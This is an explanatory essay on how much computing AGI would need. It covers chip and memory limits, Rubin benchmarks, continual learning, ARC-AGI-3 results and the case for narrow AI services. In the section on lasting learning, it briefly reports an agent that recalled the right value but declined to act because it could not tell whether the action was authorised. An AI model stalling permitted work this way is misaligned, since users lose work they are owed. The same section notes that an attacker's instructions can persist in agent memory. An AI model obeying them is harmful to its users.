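The training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses 800 trillion tokens and lasts about seven months. At the pace of speech, 200 tokens a minute, one copy of the model would write about 62 million tokens in that time. The hardware could run about 40 million copies at once. Because the copies could work around the clock, and a full-time employee works only about a quarter of the hours in a week, their output could match that of some 160 million employees.

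If a developer spends the same training compute on a network a tenth of the size and ten times as many tokens, the same hardware can run ten times as many copies. Long reasoning reduces the number of copies. If a model writes 100 tokens of private reasoning for every token of its answer, the hardware can run only about 400,000 copies answering at the pace of speech.

Memory limits can reduce the number of copies further. By the same formula, the 10,000 H100s that could train a model with 100 billion parameters in three and a half days could then run 6 million copies of it. But the chips have 800 terabytes of memory in total, and each conversation may need a cache of about 8 gigabytes, so fewer than 100,000 conversations fit at once. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so each conversation can produce some 40 tokens a second, 12 times the pace of speech. The total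 output equals that of about 1.2 million copies talking at normal speed, a fifth of what the chips' arithmetic speed alone would allow.

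## The view that chips are too near their physical limits

Larger versions of present models can reach AGI only if developers can afford far more computation than they use now. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) argues that they won't be able to, because chips have almost stopped improving. Tim Dettmers, whose 2015 estimate of the brain's speed was among the highest, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for methods of running neural networks with lower-precision numbers.

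Dettmers starts from the fact that a chip has to bring numbers together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data, and he says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. For example, a processor's caches, the small memories close to its arithmetic units, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the data has further to travel. He says memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough.

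He thinks the transformer is also close to the best that physics allows. It alternates between processing each token separately and using attention to gather information from other tokens, and he considers these the simplest ways to do the two jobs. He therefore expects only small gains from new kinds of attention.

Dettmers also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources, because most new ideas refine old ones and each refinement adds less than the last. Scaling laws fit this pattern, since halving a language model's avoidable error takes about a hundred times the computation. He says better chips used to offset this growth, but that performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers (tensor cores), stacked high-bandwidth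 memory (HBM), and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thought "maybe one, maybe two more years" of scaling were left.

He is right that chips have little more to gain from lower precision. Going from 32 bits to 4 made them about eight times as fast, and going from 4 to 1 would add at most another factor of four. Developers already run models with 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek V4, for example, comes with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit parameters, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies and tests AI chips.

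Progress in AI may continue to matter, because even a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot when one wrong step can ruin a long job. Dettmers's comparison with biology is also weak. He says the human brain can't grow any larger because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food for two bigger brains. A data centre has no such limit, and one that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. The brain runs on 20 watts, so physics allows general intelligence at that power, and his case has to rest on what digital chips can do at a bearable cost.

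Dettmers's conclusion depends partly on his definition of AGI, which requires economically meaningful physical work. He expects little from robots because data about the physical world is too expensive to collect. A system that could do every remote job but no physical work would not meet his definition, however much chips improved.

### How memory limits speed

The cost of moving data puts a limit on how fast a model can answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. To produce it, the chip must read every parameter that the token passes through. For a single user, therefore:

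tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the active parameters

NVIDIA's GB300, a 2025 chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, can hold the 200-gigabyte example model and read it at 8 terabytes a second. Reading all the parameters once for each token takes 200 / 8,000 = 0.025 seconds, so the user gets at most 40 tokens a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Storing the parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the model to 50 gigabytes and raises the limit fourfold.

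| Hardware | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Limit at 200 GB (tokens/s) | Limit at 50 GB (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three H100s | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| One GB300 | 8 | 40 | 160 |
| One Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 chip | 22 | 110 | 440 |
| Eight B200s, the generation after the H100 | 64 | 320 | 1,280 |

Operators serve many users at once so that they can share each read from memory. For each user, the chip does two operations with every two-byte parameter it reads, or one operation per byte. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read 3.35 trillion bytes, so about 295 users can share each read before arithmetic becomes the limit, whatever the size of the model.

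Users can't share their key-value caches, though. If each conversation's cache takes 8 gigabytes, a GB300 has room for only 11 conversations alongside the 200-gigabyte model. Reading the full memory takes 36 milliseconds, so each user gets about 28 tokens a second and the chip produces about 300 in total.

A rack does better because 72 chips can share one copy of the model. That leaves room for about 36 conversations per chip, and each chip could produce about 990 tokens a second if the links between chips caused no delay. Memory capacity therefore matters as well as bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* compares the GB300 with the older GB200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory. On one large model at moderate speeds, the GB300's extra memory allowed a more efficient arrangement that gave 2.31 times the performance per dollar, even though the GB300 cost 20 percent more to own.

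Long conversations make the problem worse. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reports that half of all requests in recorded sessions with coding agents contain more than 140,000 tokens. At 8 gigabytes for every 8,000 tokens, a cache for 140,000 tokens would take up 140 gigabytes, and the rack could hold only two per chip. Many newer models use more compact caches. In an interview published as StationLM's *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who runs a chip start-up, calls sparse attention, in which a model uses only part of the earlier text, a big improvement. But he doesn't think it solves the problem, and he says HBM is "not getting hugely better".

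When serving a single user, real machines run much more slowly than their memory bandwidth allows. One example from SemiAnalysis is GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model that reads about 42 gigabytes per token in 8-bit form. Eight B200s, with a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second, could in theory produce about 1,500 tokens a second. The best conventional software reached 136 in 8-bit tests. TileRT, which runs the whole model as one continuous operation instead of thousands of short ones, reached 494. Much of the remaining gap comes from latency, the delay before each operation or memory request starts.

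Serving each user faster reduces a chip's total output. In one of SemiAnalysis's tests, raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second for each user cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

One way around the limit is speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so a single read can yield several tokens. Another is to put the memory on the processor itself, as Cerebras does with a chip the size of a dinner plate. The chip reads 21,000 terabytes a second, about 2,600 times as fast as a GB300, but holds only 44 gigabytes, so the 200-gigabyte model would need five chips. SemiAnalysis reports that Cerebras runs a 70-billion-parameter model faster than any server with eight graphics chips can.

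The limit matters much less for training, because a training program processes millions of tokens in each step, so reading the parameters adds almost nothing to the work per token. The limit can make an AGI slow or expensive to run, but it doesn't stop anyone from training one.

### How much room the existing chips have left

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied to Dettmers the same month. He also leads the team at Together AI, a cloud company, that writes kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20 percent of the chips' peak speed, and inference often less than 10 percent. Fu adds that developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips,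 so those models showed little of what the newest clusters could do.

In HumanX's announcement for one of his talks, *Building for compute that doesn’t exist yet (but almost does)*, he estimates that clusters could be ten times as large, chips two to three times as fast, and efficiency at least three times as high. Multiplied together, these give a gain of 60 to 90 times, which he rounds up to "two orders of magnitude".

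The largest of these factors, the number of chips, doesn't rebut Dettmers's argument. A cluster with ten times as many chips costs roughly ten times as much, and he says progress now takes this kind of exponential spending. The other two factors together multiply computation by six to nine. Under the scaling law fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues, that increase would reduce a model's avoidable error by only about a quarter.

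Fu's figure for training also depends on which peak speed he compares with. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth at 390 trillion operations a second per chip, according to a statement that Nesov quotes. That is 20 percent of an H100's dense 8-bit peak but 39 percent of its 16-bit peak. The difference may explain why HumanX puts typical efficiency at 35 to 45 percent. A team that already gets 40 percent of the relevant peak can't improve threefold without moving to lower precision, because it would need 120 percent of that peak. Fu does count 4-bit training among the gains still to come.

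His case is stronger for inference. In April 2026 NVIDIA reported that GB300 racks produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens on one benchmark as they had six months earlier, with the same hardware and power. Some of that gain was probably catching up, because software for a new chip starts out immature.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing the model, its software and the chip together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. A hundredfold gain takes nearly seven doublings that don't overlap. Dettmers would object that improvements to one system usually do overlap, so each one leaves less for the next.

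The two men disagree less about AI's uses. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), both recommended coding agents, and Fu said that agents could already help write kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming work. If so, AI can help recover the wasted capacity he describes.

### What the chips of 2026 achieved

Dettmers wrote that graphics chips would "no longer improve meaningfully", apart from better HBM and cheaper packaging. Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell, is the first large test of that claim. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300, and that its tensor cores do 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as Blackwell's. They think the delay for each memory request is unlikely to have improved.

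Rubin can also store parameters in about 3 bits. Each 3-bit number points to an entry in a small table of 8-bit values, and the chip calculates with those values. Compared with a common 4-bit format, this saves about a quarter of the memory, but the arithmetic runs at the slower 8-bit speed. Dettmers had predicted such trade-offs between memory and calculation.

The cloud company CoreWeave measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin as from the GB200 at the same speed per user. But Ibarra and colleagues point out that the comparison used the GB200's software from 2025. They compared Rubin with both Blackwell chips running the software of July 2026:

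| Speed for each user | Tokens per megawatt, Rubin against GB300 | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens/s | about 2 times | about 1.5 times cheaper than GB200 |
| 200 tokens/s | about 4 times | about 3 times cheaper than GB200 |
| 300 tokens/s | 5.4 times | about 5 times cheaper than GB300 |

The last row overstates Rubin's advantage, because the GB300 can barely reach 300 tokens a second. The same caution applies to NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, which puts Rubin's best result on coding-agent work at 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt.

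The gain is smaller when many users share the chips and speed matters less. In benchmark results that NVIDIA lists, 72 Rubin chips produced about 1.18 million tokens a second, or 16,400 per chip, and 288 GB300s produced about 2.71 million, or 9,400 per chip. Rubin's output per chip was thus 75 percent higher. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, against $2.36 for a GB300, so each token was only about 14 percent cheaper. The saving should grow as Rubin's software matures.

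Dettmers was therefore wrong about chips in general, though he had allowed for improvements in memory, which account for much of Rubin's advantage at high speeds. Early results on bulk work are closer to his prediction. Buyers may also get more for their money by changing supplier. SemiAnalysis finds that Amazon's Trainium3 chip performs better for its total cost than the GB300.

### The shortage of memory

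Memory supply now limits AI more than Dettmers's essay suggested. SK Hynix, a leading maker of HBM, expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026). The company has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). Customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can ship (Nexithon Technologies, *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029*, 2026).

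The shortage has affected chip specifications. Nexithon Technologies reports that NVIDIA lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13 percent so that more of the available memory would meet its requirements. If the cut applies to the 22 terabytes a second in the table of speed limits, one chip could read about 19 terabytes a second, and the limit for the 200-gigabyte model would fall from 110 tokens a second to about 96.

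Much of what buyers pay for this memory is the manufacturer's profit, not a result of physical limits. In the third quarter of 2026 SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, so its customers paid about five times its operating costs. New factories could eventually bring prices down, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, discusses the risk of overcapacity later. SK Hynix also benefits when customers expect scarcity and sign long contracts, so its forecast calls for some caution.

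### Whether models stopped improving

Dettmers called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and suspected that progress was reaching a plateau. He allowed two years for this, and the first has passed without a plateau. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster after February 2026 than before, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising.

But larger training runs may not account for most of the progress, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took far less computation to train than Grok 4. Dettmers had warned that expensive hardware could become a liability if better methods contributed more than scale did. Methods did improve, but chip buyers are still signing contracts years in advance for memory, partly because each improvement gives them more uses for the same chips.

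## The view that present designs lack necessary abilities

More hardware won't supply an ability that a program lacks, such as remembering last week's work. On this view, AGI requires new software, and estimates of computing demand based on present models don't apply to it. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems, including continual learning, learning from video and data efficiency. It asserts that large language models "have made no progress on any of these problems".

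Results from 2026 contradict that claim for several of the abilities said to be missing. Lasting learning has proved harder to achieve, and how developers achieve it could change what hardware AGI needs.

### A score of zero

Hendrycks and colleagues' test shows in detail where models fall short. Its ten domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built on a century of statistical work with mental tests. Each domain is worth 10 points:

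| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The storage tests consist of tasks any office assistant can do, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day, summarising the ending of a draft seen the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the team agreed that week. Both models scored zero on every part because their parameters stay fixed after training and each session starts blank. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide this weakness with "capability contortions", such as putting a whole project into the model's context. They warn that a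 system scoring 90 percent overall but zero on storage would still have a form of amnesia.

That warning applies to their own total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights give a model nine points for speed even if it can retain nothing. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so it falls close to zero when one score is near zero. GPT-5's four working-memory scores average 43.8 out of 100, but their geometric mean is 1.9. This method penalizes a single low score too heavily. A deaf person would be rated as having almost no working memory because one of the four tests uses sound.

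The framework's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so models released in 2026 have no official score. The writer Benjamin Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if it ran as an agent. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024 but smaller than the transformer. Khoja, who helped write the test, gives a 50 percent chance that a public model will score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

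### Learning that lasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of continual learning the main obstacle to AGI. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) summarises his analogy with learning the saxophone, in which a child tries a piece once and leaves written notes for the next child, who has also never played. However good the notes become, none of the children will become a musician. Similarly, a model given notes from earlier attempts still lacks the practice that lets an employee improve over months on the job.

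Developers could keep all of a model's past input in its context. Someone who takes in language at the pace of speech for 2,000 working hours a year processes about 24 million tokens. At the earlier figure of 8 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens, or one megabyte per token, the key-value cache for that year would take up 24 terabytes, the memory of 300 H100s, for one user. Attention would also take several hundred times as much computation per token as the rest of the model. Newer models have more compact caches, but even a tenfold reduction would still require 30 chips per user. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a test of memory in agents, already uses histories of more than 100 million tokens.

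Written notes take far less storage and computation. The text of those 24 million tokens fits in about 100 megabytes on a disk, and the model can search it and read only the relevant parts. Reading 10,000 tokens of notes takes the 100-billion-parameter example model 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or five seconds on one H100 at 40 percent efficiency.

It is difficult to decide what an agent should store in memory and when it should trust what it has stored. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that stale notes can mislead an agent, and that an attacker's instructions can stay in its memory from one session to the next. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that without memory, even Claude Opus 4.8 completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions, as one would expect. With memory, the agent sometimes recalled the right value but declined to act on it because it couldn't tell whether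 anyone had authorised it. This finding is based on 50 episodes with two models, so it may not be general.

Most tests of such systems also cover short histories. *Ground Truth First* (2026) argues that these tests can rank memory systems wrongly for an assistant that has to work for months.

Patel objects to notes as such, since much of a skill is hard to put into words. Changing the parameters comes closer to what people do, and the hardware this requires depends on how many of them change. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has about 20,700 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for 99 users if each has a cache and a private copy of the 200-gigabyte example model, compared with nearly 2,600 users if they share one copy. Each read of a private copy also serves only its owner, so the rack's total output is about 26 times lower than with a shared copy.

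Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the main model stays fixed. LoRA, the common type, adds two thin grids of numbers beside each large one. A large grid of 8,000 by 8,000 holds 64 million parameters, while two thin grids of 8,000 by 16 together hold 256,000, or 0.4 percent as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the example model takes up 0.8 gigabytes per user.

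| How the model keeps a year of one user's work | Chip memory per user | Users per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the context | 24,000 GB | less than 1 |
| A private copy of the model | 208 GB | 99 |
| An adapter | 8.8 GB | about 2,300 |
| Notes on a disk | 8 GB | nearly 2,600 |

The last three rows include an 8-gigabyte cache for the conversation in progress.

Learning from a day's work would take little computation. A working day at the pace of speech is 96,000 tokens, and one training pass over them takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or under two and a half minutes on an H100. But present methods seldom learn a fact reliably from one reading, and training on new material tends to damage older skills. It is unclear whether 0.4 percent of the parameters could hold what a person learns in years on a job. If learning needs a lot of spare capacity, as Cannell argued against Byrnes, the cost would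 rise from the adapter's figure towards the private copy's. Present designs therefore lack a method for this kind of learning, and until somebody has one, its effect on the cost of running AGI could be anything from negligible to a factor of 26.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks AI needs more fundamental advances before it can understand how the physical world behaves. He wants machines to have a world model, an internal way to predict what will happen next and what an action would change. Khoja and Hiscott discuss his view alongside IntPhys 2, a Meta benchmark that tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. In October 2025, the best models did only slightly better than chance.

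Khoja and Hiscott still expect ordinary engineering to be enough, because models were improving fast on other visual tests. On part of SPACE, a spatial-reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent about 15 months later. People scored 88.9 percent. These gains are encouraging but indirect evidence that models can learn something about physics, since a model can learn to rotate shapes without learning that a ball can't pass through a wall. General-purpose models have also begun to control robots, which is more direct evidence.

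Video needs a lot of memory. If a model turns each frame into 256 tokens and processes ten frames a second, an hour of video comes to about 9 million tokens, nearly 800 times as many as an hour of speech. The example model could process them as they arrive with about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, not much more than one H100 sustains. But at a megabyte per token, the cache for that hour would take up 9 terabytes, the memory of about 115 H100s. LeCun's own designs predict a compact summary of the next moment instead of every detail of the picture. A better design could therefore greatly reduce the hardware needed for video, as well as add an ability.

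### New tasks from few examples

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the example of a person learning to drive in a few dozen hours. François Chollet, an AI researcher and the designer of the ARC tests, has argued that language models can't learn in this way. In *Future of AI*, from Deep Learning with Python, he describes a model as a store of millions of small text-processing programs, memorised in training and reused on request. He writes that a model is "helpless" when given something with no direct equivalent in its training data.

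In the first two ARC tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces these puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. It also counts the actions a player needs, because a system that learns efficiently should need few.

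In spring 2026, results favoured Chollet's view. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. In a typical failure, the model correctly identified what one action did but then misinterpreted the game as a whole.

A few months later, much of the problem turned out to be memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other condensed old parts of the conversation when it grew long. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official conditions.

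GPT-6 Astra, released in September, went much further. ARC Prize ran it both with only the notes it chose to carry forward and with OpenAI's own system for retaining and condensing its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, own notes only | Cost ($ thousands) | Score, retained reasoning | Cost ($ thousands) |
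|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 26 | 98.6% | 17 |
| High | 54.8% | 41 | 99.9% | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 48 | 98.4% | 19 |
| None | 35.2% | 50 | 96.7% | 23 |

Retaining its reasoning helped Astra more than thinking longer did. At the lowest effort setting, Astra scored higher with retained reasoning than its best score with notes alone. It also needed less computing, because it didn't have to work things out again. In games that both set-ups solved, retained reasoning cut the tokens by 49 percent and made the run 3.66 times as fast.

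At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It wrote itself notes in a shorthand resembling algebra, and when given a programming tool, it built a maze solver and a simulation of moving guards for one game. Chollet's claim that models are "helpless" may have been fair to the ones he had in mind, but it doesn't hold for Astra on tasks of this kind.

ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, since the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals. Its figures also show a large gap in energy use between Astra and people. It estimates that a person's brain would use less than a dollar's worth of electricity on a thousand of these games. Astra's best run cost $18,817, although that price covers much more than electricity. Astra needed as little experience as people did, but nothing suggests that it came close to using as little computation.

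Better software has also cut the hardware needed for these tests. Entries in the ARC Prize contest must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026, and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. Frieder started from an open model with 176 billion parameters, removed some of its parallel blocks and stored most of the remaining parameters at 3 bits each. Even without the removals, 176 billion parameters would take only 66 gigabytes at that precision. Frieder also moved the attention history to the computer's main memory to save space on the single workstation card that ran the system. The system ran for nine hours and scored 75.56 percent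 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

The agents in this system learned each game without changing the model's parameters. They tested guesses in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, failed guesses and useful scripts to files. These files served the same purpose as the notes in Patel's example of the child, and they worked over nine hours. Frieder attributes the score to many improvements together, not to one new idea.

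Other designs can solve some ARC puzzles with very little hardware. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest rules that reproduce the examples. It solves 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so the cheapest methods fall behind quickly as the puzzles get harder.

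### Learning from experience, and work that is hard to check

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks imitation is the wrong foundation for general intelligence. A language model learns what people would write, whereas an animal learns throughout its life by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. In his view, a system that only imitates has no goal of its own and no way to discover that it is wrong.

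Developers have moved partway toward his position by adding reinforcement learning after pretraining. It works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, where models made large gains in 2026. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades, and in November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

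Present designs can reason through hard problems, such as finding a proof. But a proof is either valid or invalid, and a model can find one without remembering what it did last month.

Learning from experience takes more computation per score than learning from text. In pretraining, a model gets a score for every token, while an attempt at a long task may run to 100,000 tokens and get only one. Producing the attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes 6 more. For the example model, 100,000 such attempts take 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1 percent of its pretraining compute. Developers therefore have enough compute for tasks of this length. Training is harder when results take months to appear, as with the long horizons that worried Cotra. A developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but adding chips won't shorten the wait for results.

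Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out AI research and write papers on it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that METR found a similar gap when it updated its test of how long a task models can complete. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful.

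Internal figures from OpenAI and Google are also lower than benchmark results suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's results with what the two companies report about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at tasks that are hard to check without improving slowly at them. He thinks it is only a couple of years behind on such tasks. One of his examples is a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research, in which models grade more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the present trend continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed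 none of the tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent.

Both views may be right, because a gap can widen while performance improves on both sides of it. Rising from zero to 16 percent in eight months is fast, but it still leaves about five in six legal tasks undone. Todd's philosophy benchmark is also easier to score than most open-ended work, since experts have already supplied the grades. The rejected papers are better evidence about independent research, though they come from a first round of trials that Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat with newer models.

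The disagreement matters for hardware. Todd thinks the usual training methods still work when answers are slow to check but take longer, in which case more computing closes the gap. He adds that finding a more efficient learning algorithm is probably a checkable task, because a researcher can measure whether a new algorithm learns faster. If so, AI might find the missing software in as little as a year, and companies with more chips could run more of the search. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that success on checkable tasks will carry over to research as a whole, which also involves choosing which algorithms are worth trying.

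## The view that narrow systems give more for less

People mostly want AI for particular jobs, such as translating a contract or finding a tumour in a scan. A system for one job can do without the abilities that other jobs require, so it may need far less computation than AGI. On this view, enough of these systems could meet most needs without AGI.

The engineer Eric Drexler gave the fullest account of such a collection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). AI research already produces systems that each perform some task, which Drexler calls a service. He argues that as AI takes over more of the research, new services become easier to develop, until together they cover almost any task. He calls the result comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In his slides for a workshop talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the C in CAIS "does the work of" the G in AGI.

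One of Drexler's examples is a self-driving car that passengers can talk to. It needs parts for vision, planning, recognising speech and working out what the speaker meant. Engineers develop these parts separately and then join them, and Drexler expects engineers to build much larger systems the same way.

He also points out that machines can pool what they learn. In 2019 Tesla was making about 100,000 cars with self-driving hardware a year. If each is driven for an hour a day, they gather more than 11 years of continuous driving every day, and one central training program can use all of it. This is an advantage over human drivers but not over general-purpose models, which also share one training run among all their copies.

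Drexler's collection of services has to include one that develops new services. That service must do the work of AI researchers, which is among the hardest tasks, and Drexler treats automated development as a form of general intelligence. So his account gives a reason to expect individual services to need little computation, but it doesn't show that a comprehensive set would need less than AGI.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that developers should stop short of AGI and build "Tool AI", which stays under human control because it never combines high autonomy, broad generality and great capability in one system. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that people would lose surprisingly little. He gives the example of physicists, who need better tools more than they need an artificial colleague. He accepts that cures for diseases would take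 longer to arrive.

Aguirre's main concern is safety, and he doesn't claim that tools would always be cheaper. He concedes that a system of many parts that people can inspect may take more engineering than one huge network. He proposes that governments cap the computation developers can use, which would make the modular design the more practical choice.

### Training costs, system by system

As evidence that narrow systems are cheap, Aguirre cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He puts its training at one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version that made the program famous, for about 11 days on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, each with roughly 12 percent of an H100's speed. If the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak, the total was:

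64 chips × 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁵ seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 7,000 times as much. Aguirre's ratio is therefore about 14 times too high, unless he meant the smaller AlphaFold of 2018, but a factor of 7,000 still supports his point.

The other systems in the table below show a less consistent pattern. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists it and the related AlphaGo Master as the first two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. xTrimoPGLM-100B is a language model for protein sequences. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, its developers trained its 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The same rule gives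 about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Movie Gen is a video generator from Meta.

| System | Job | Estimated training FLOP | Runs that would equal Grok 4's | Estimated cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein shapes | 3 × 10²¹ | 170,000 | About $10,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | More than 10²³ | Fewer than 5,000 | $35 million |
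| GPT-3 | General-purpose | 3 × 10²³ | 1,600 | $4.6 million |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein sequences | 6 × 10²³ | 830 | $3 to $6 million |
| Movie Gen | Video | Just under 10²⁵ | Just over 50 | Unknown |
| GPT-4 | General-purpose | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 24 | $40 million |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 | $350 million |
| Driving systems | Driving | Undisclosed | – | – |
| Meta's GEM | Choosing advertisements | Undisclosed | – | – |

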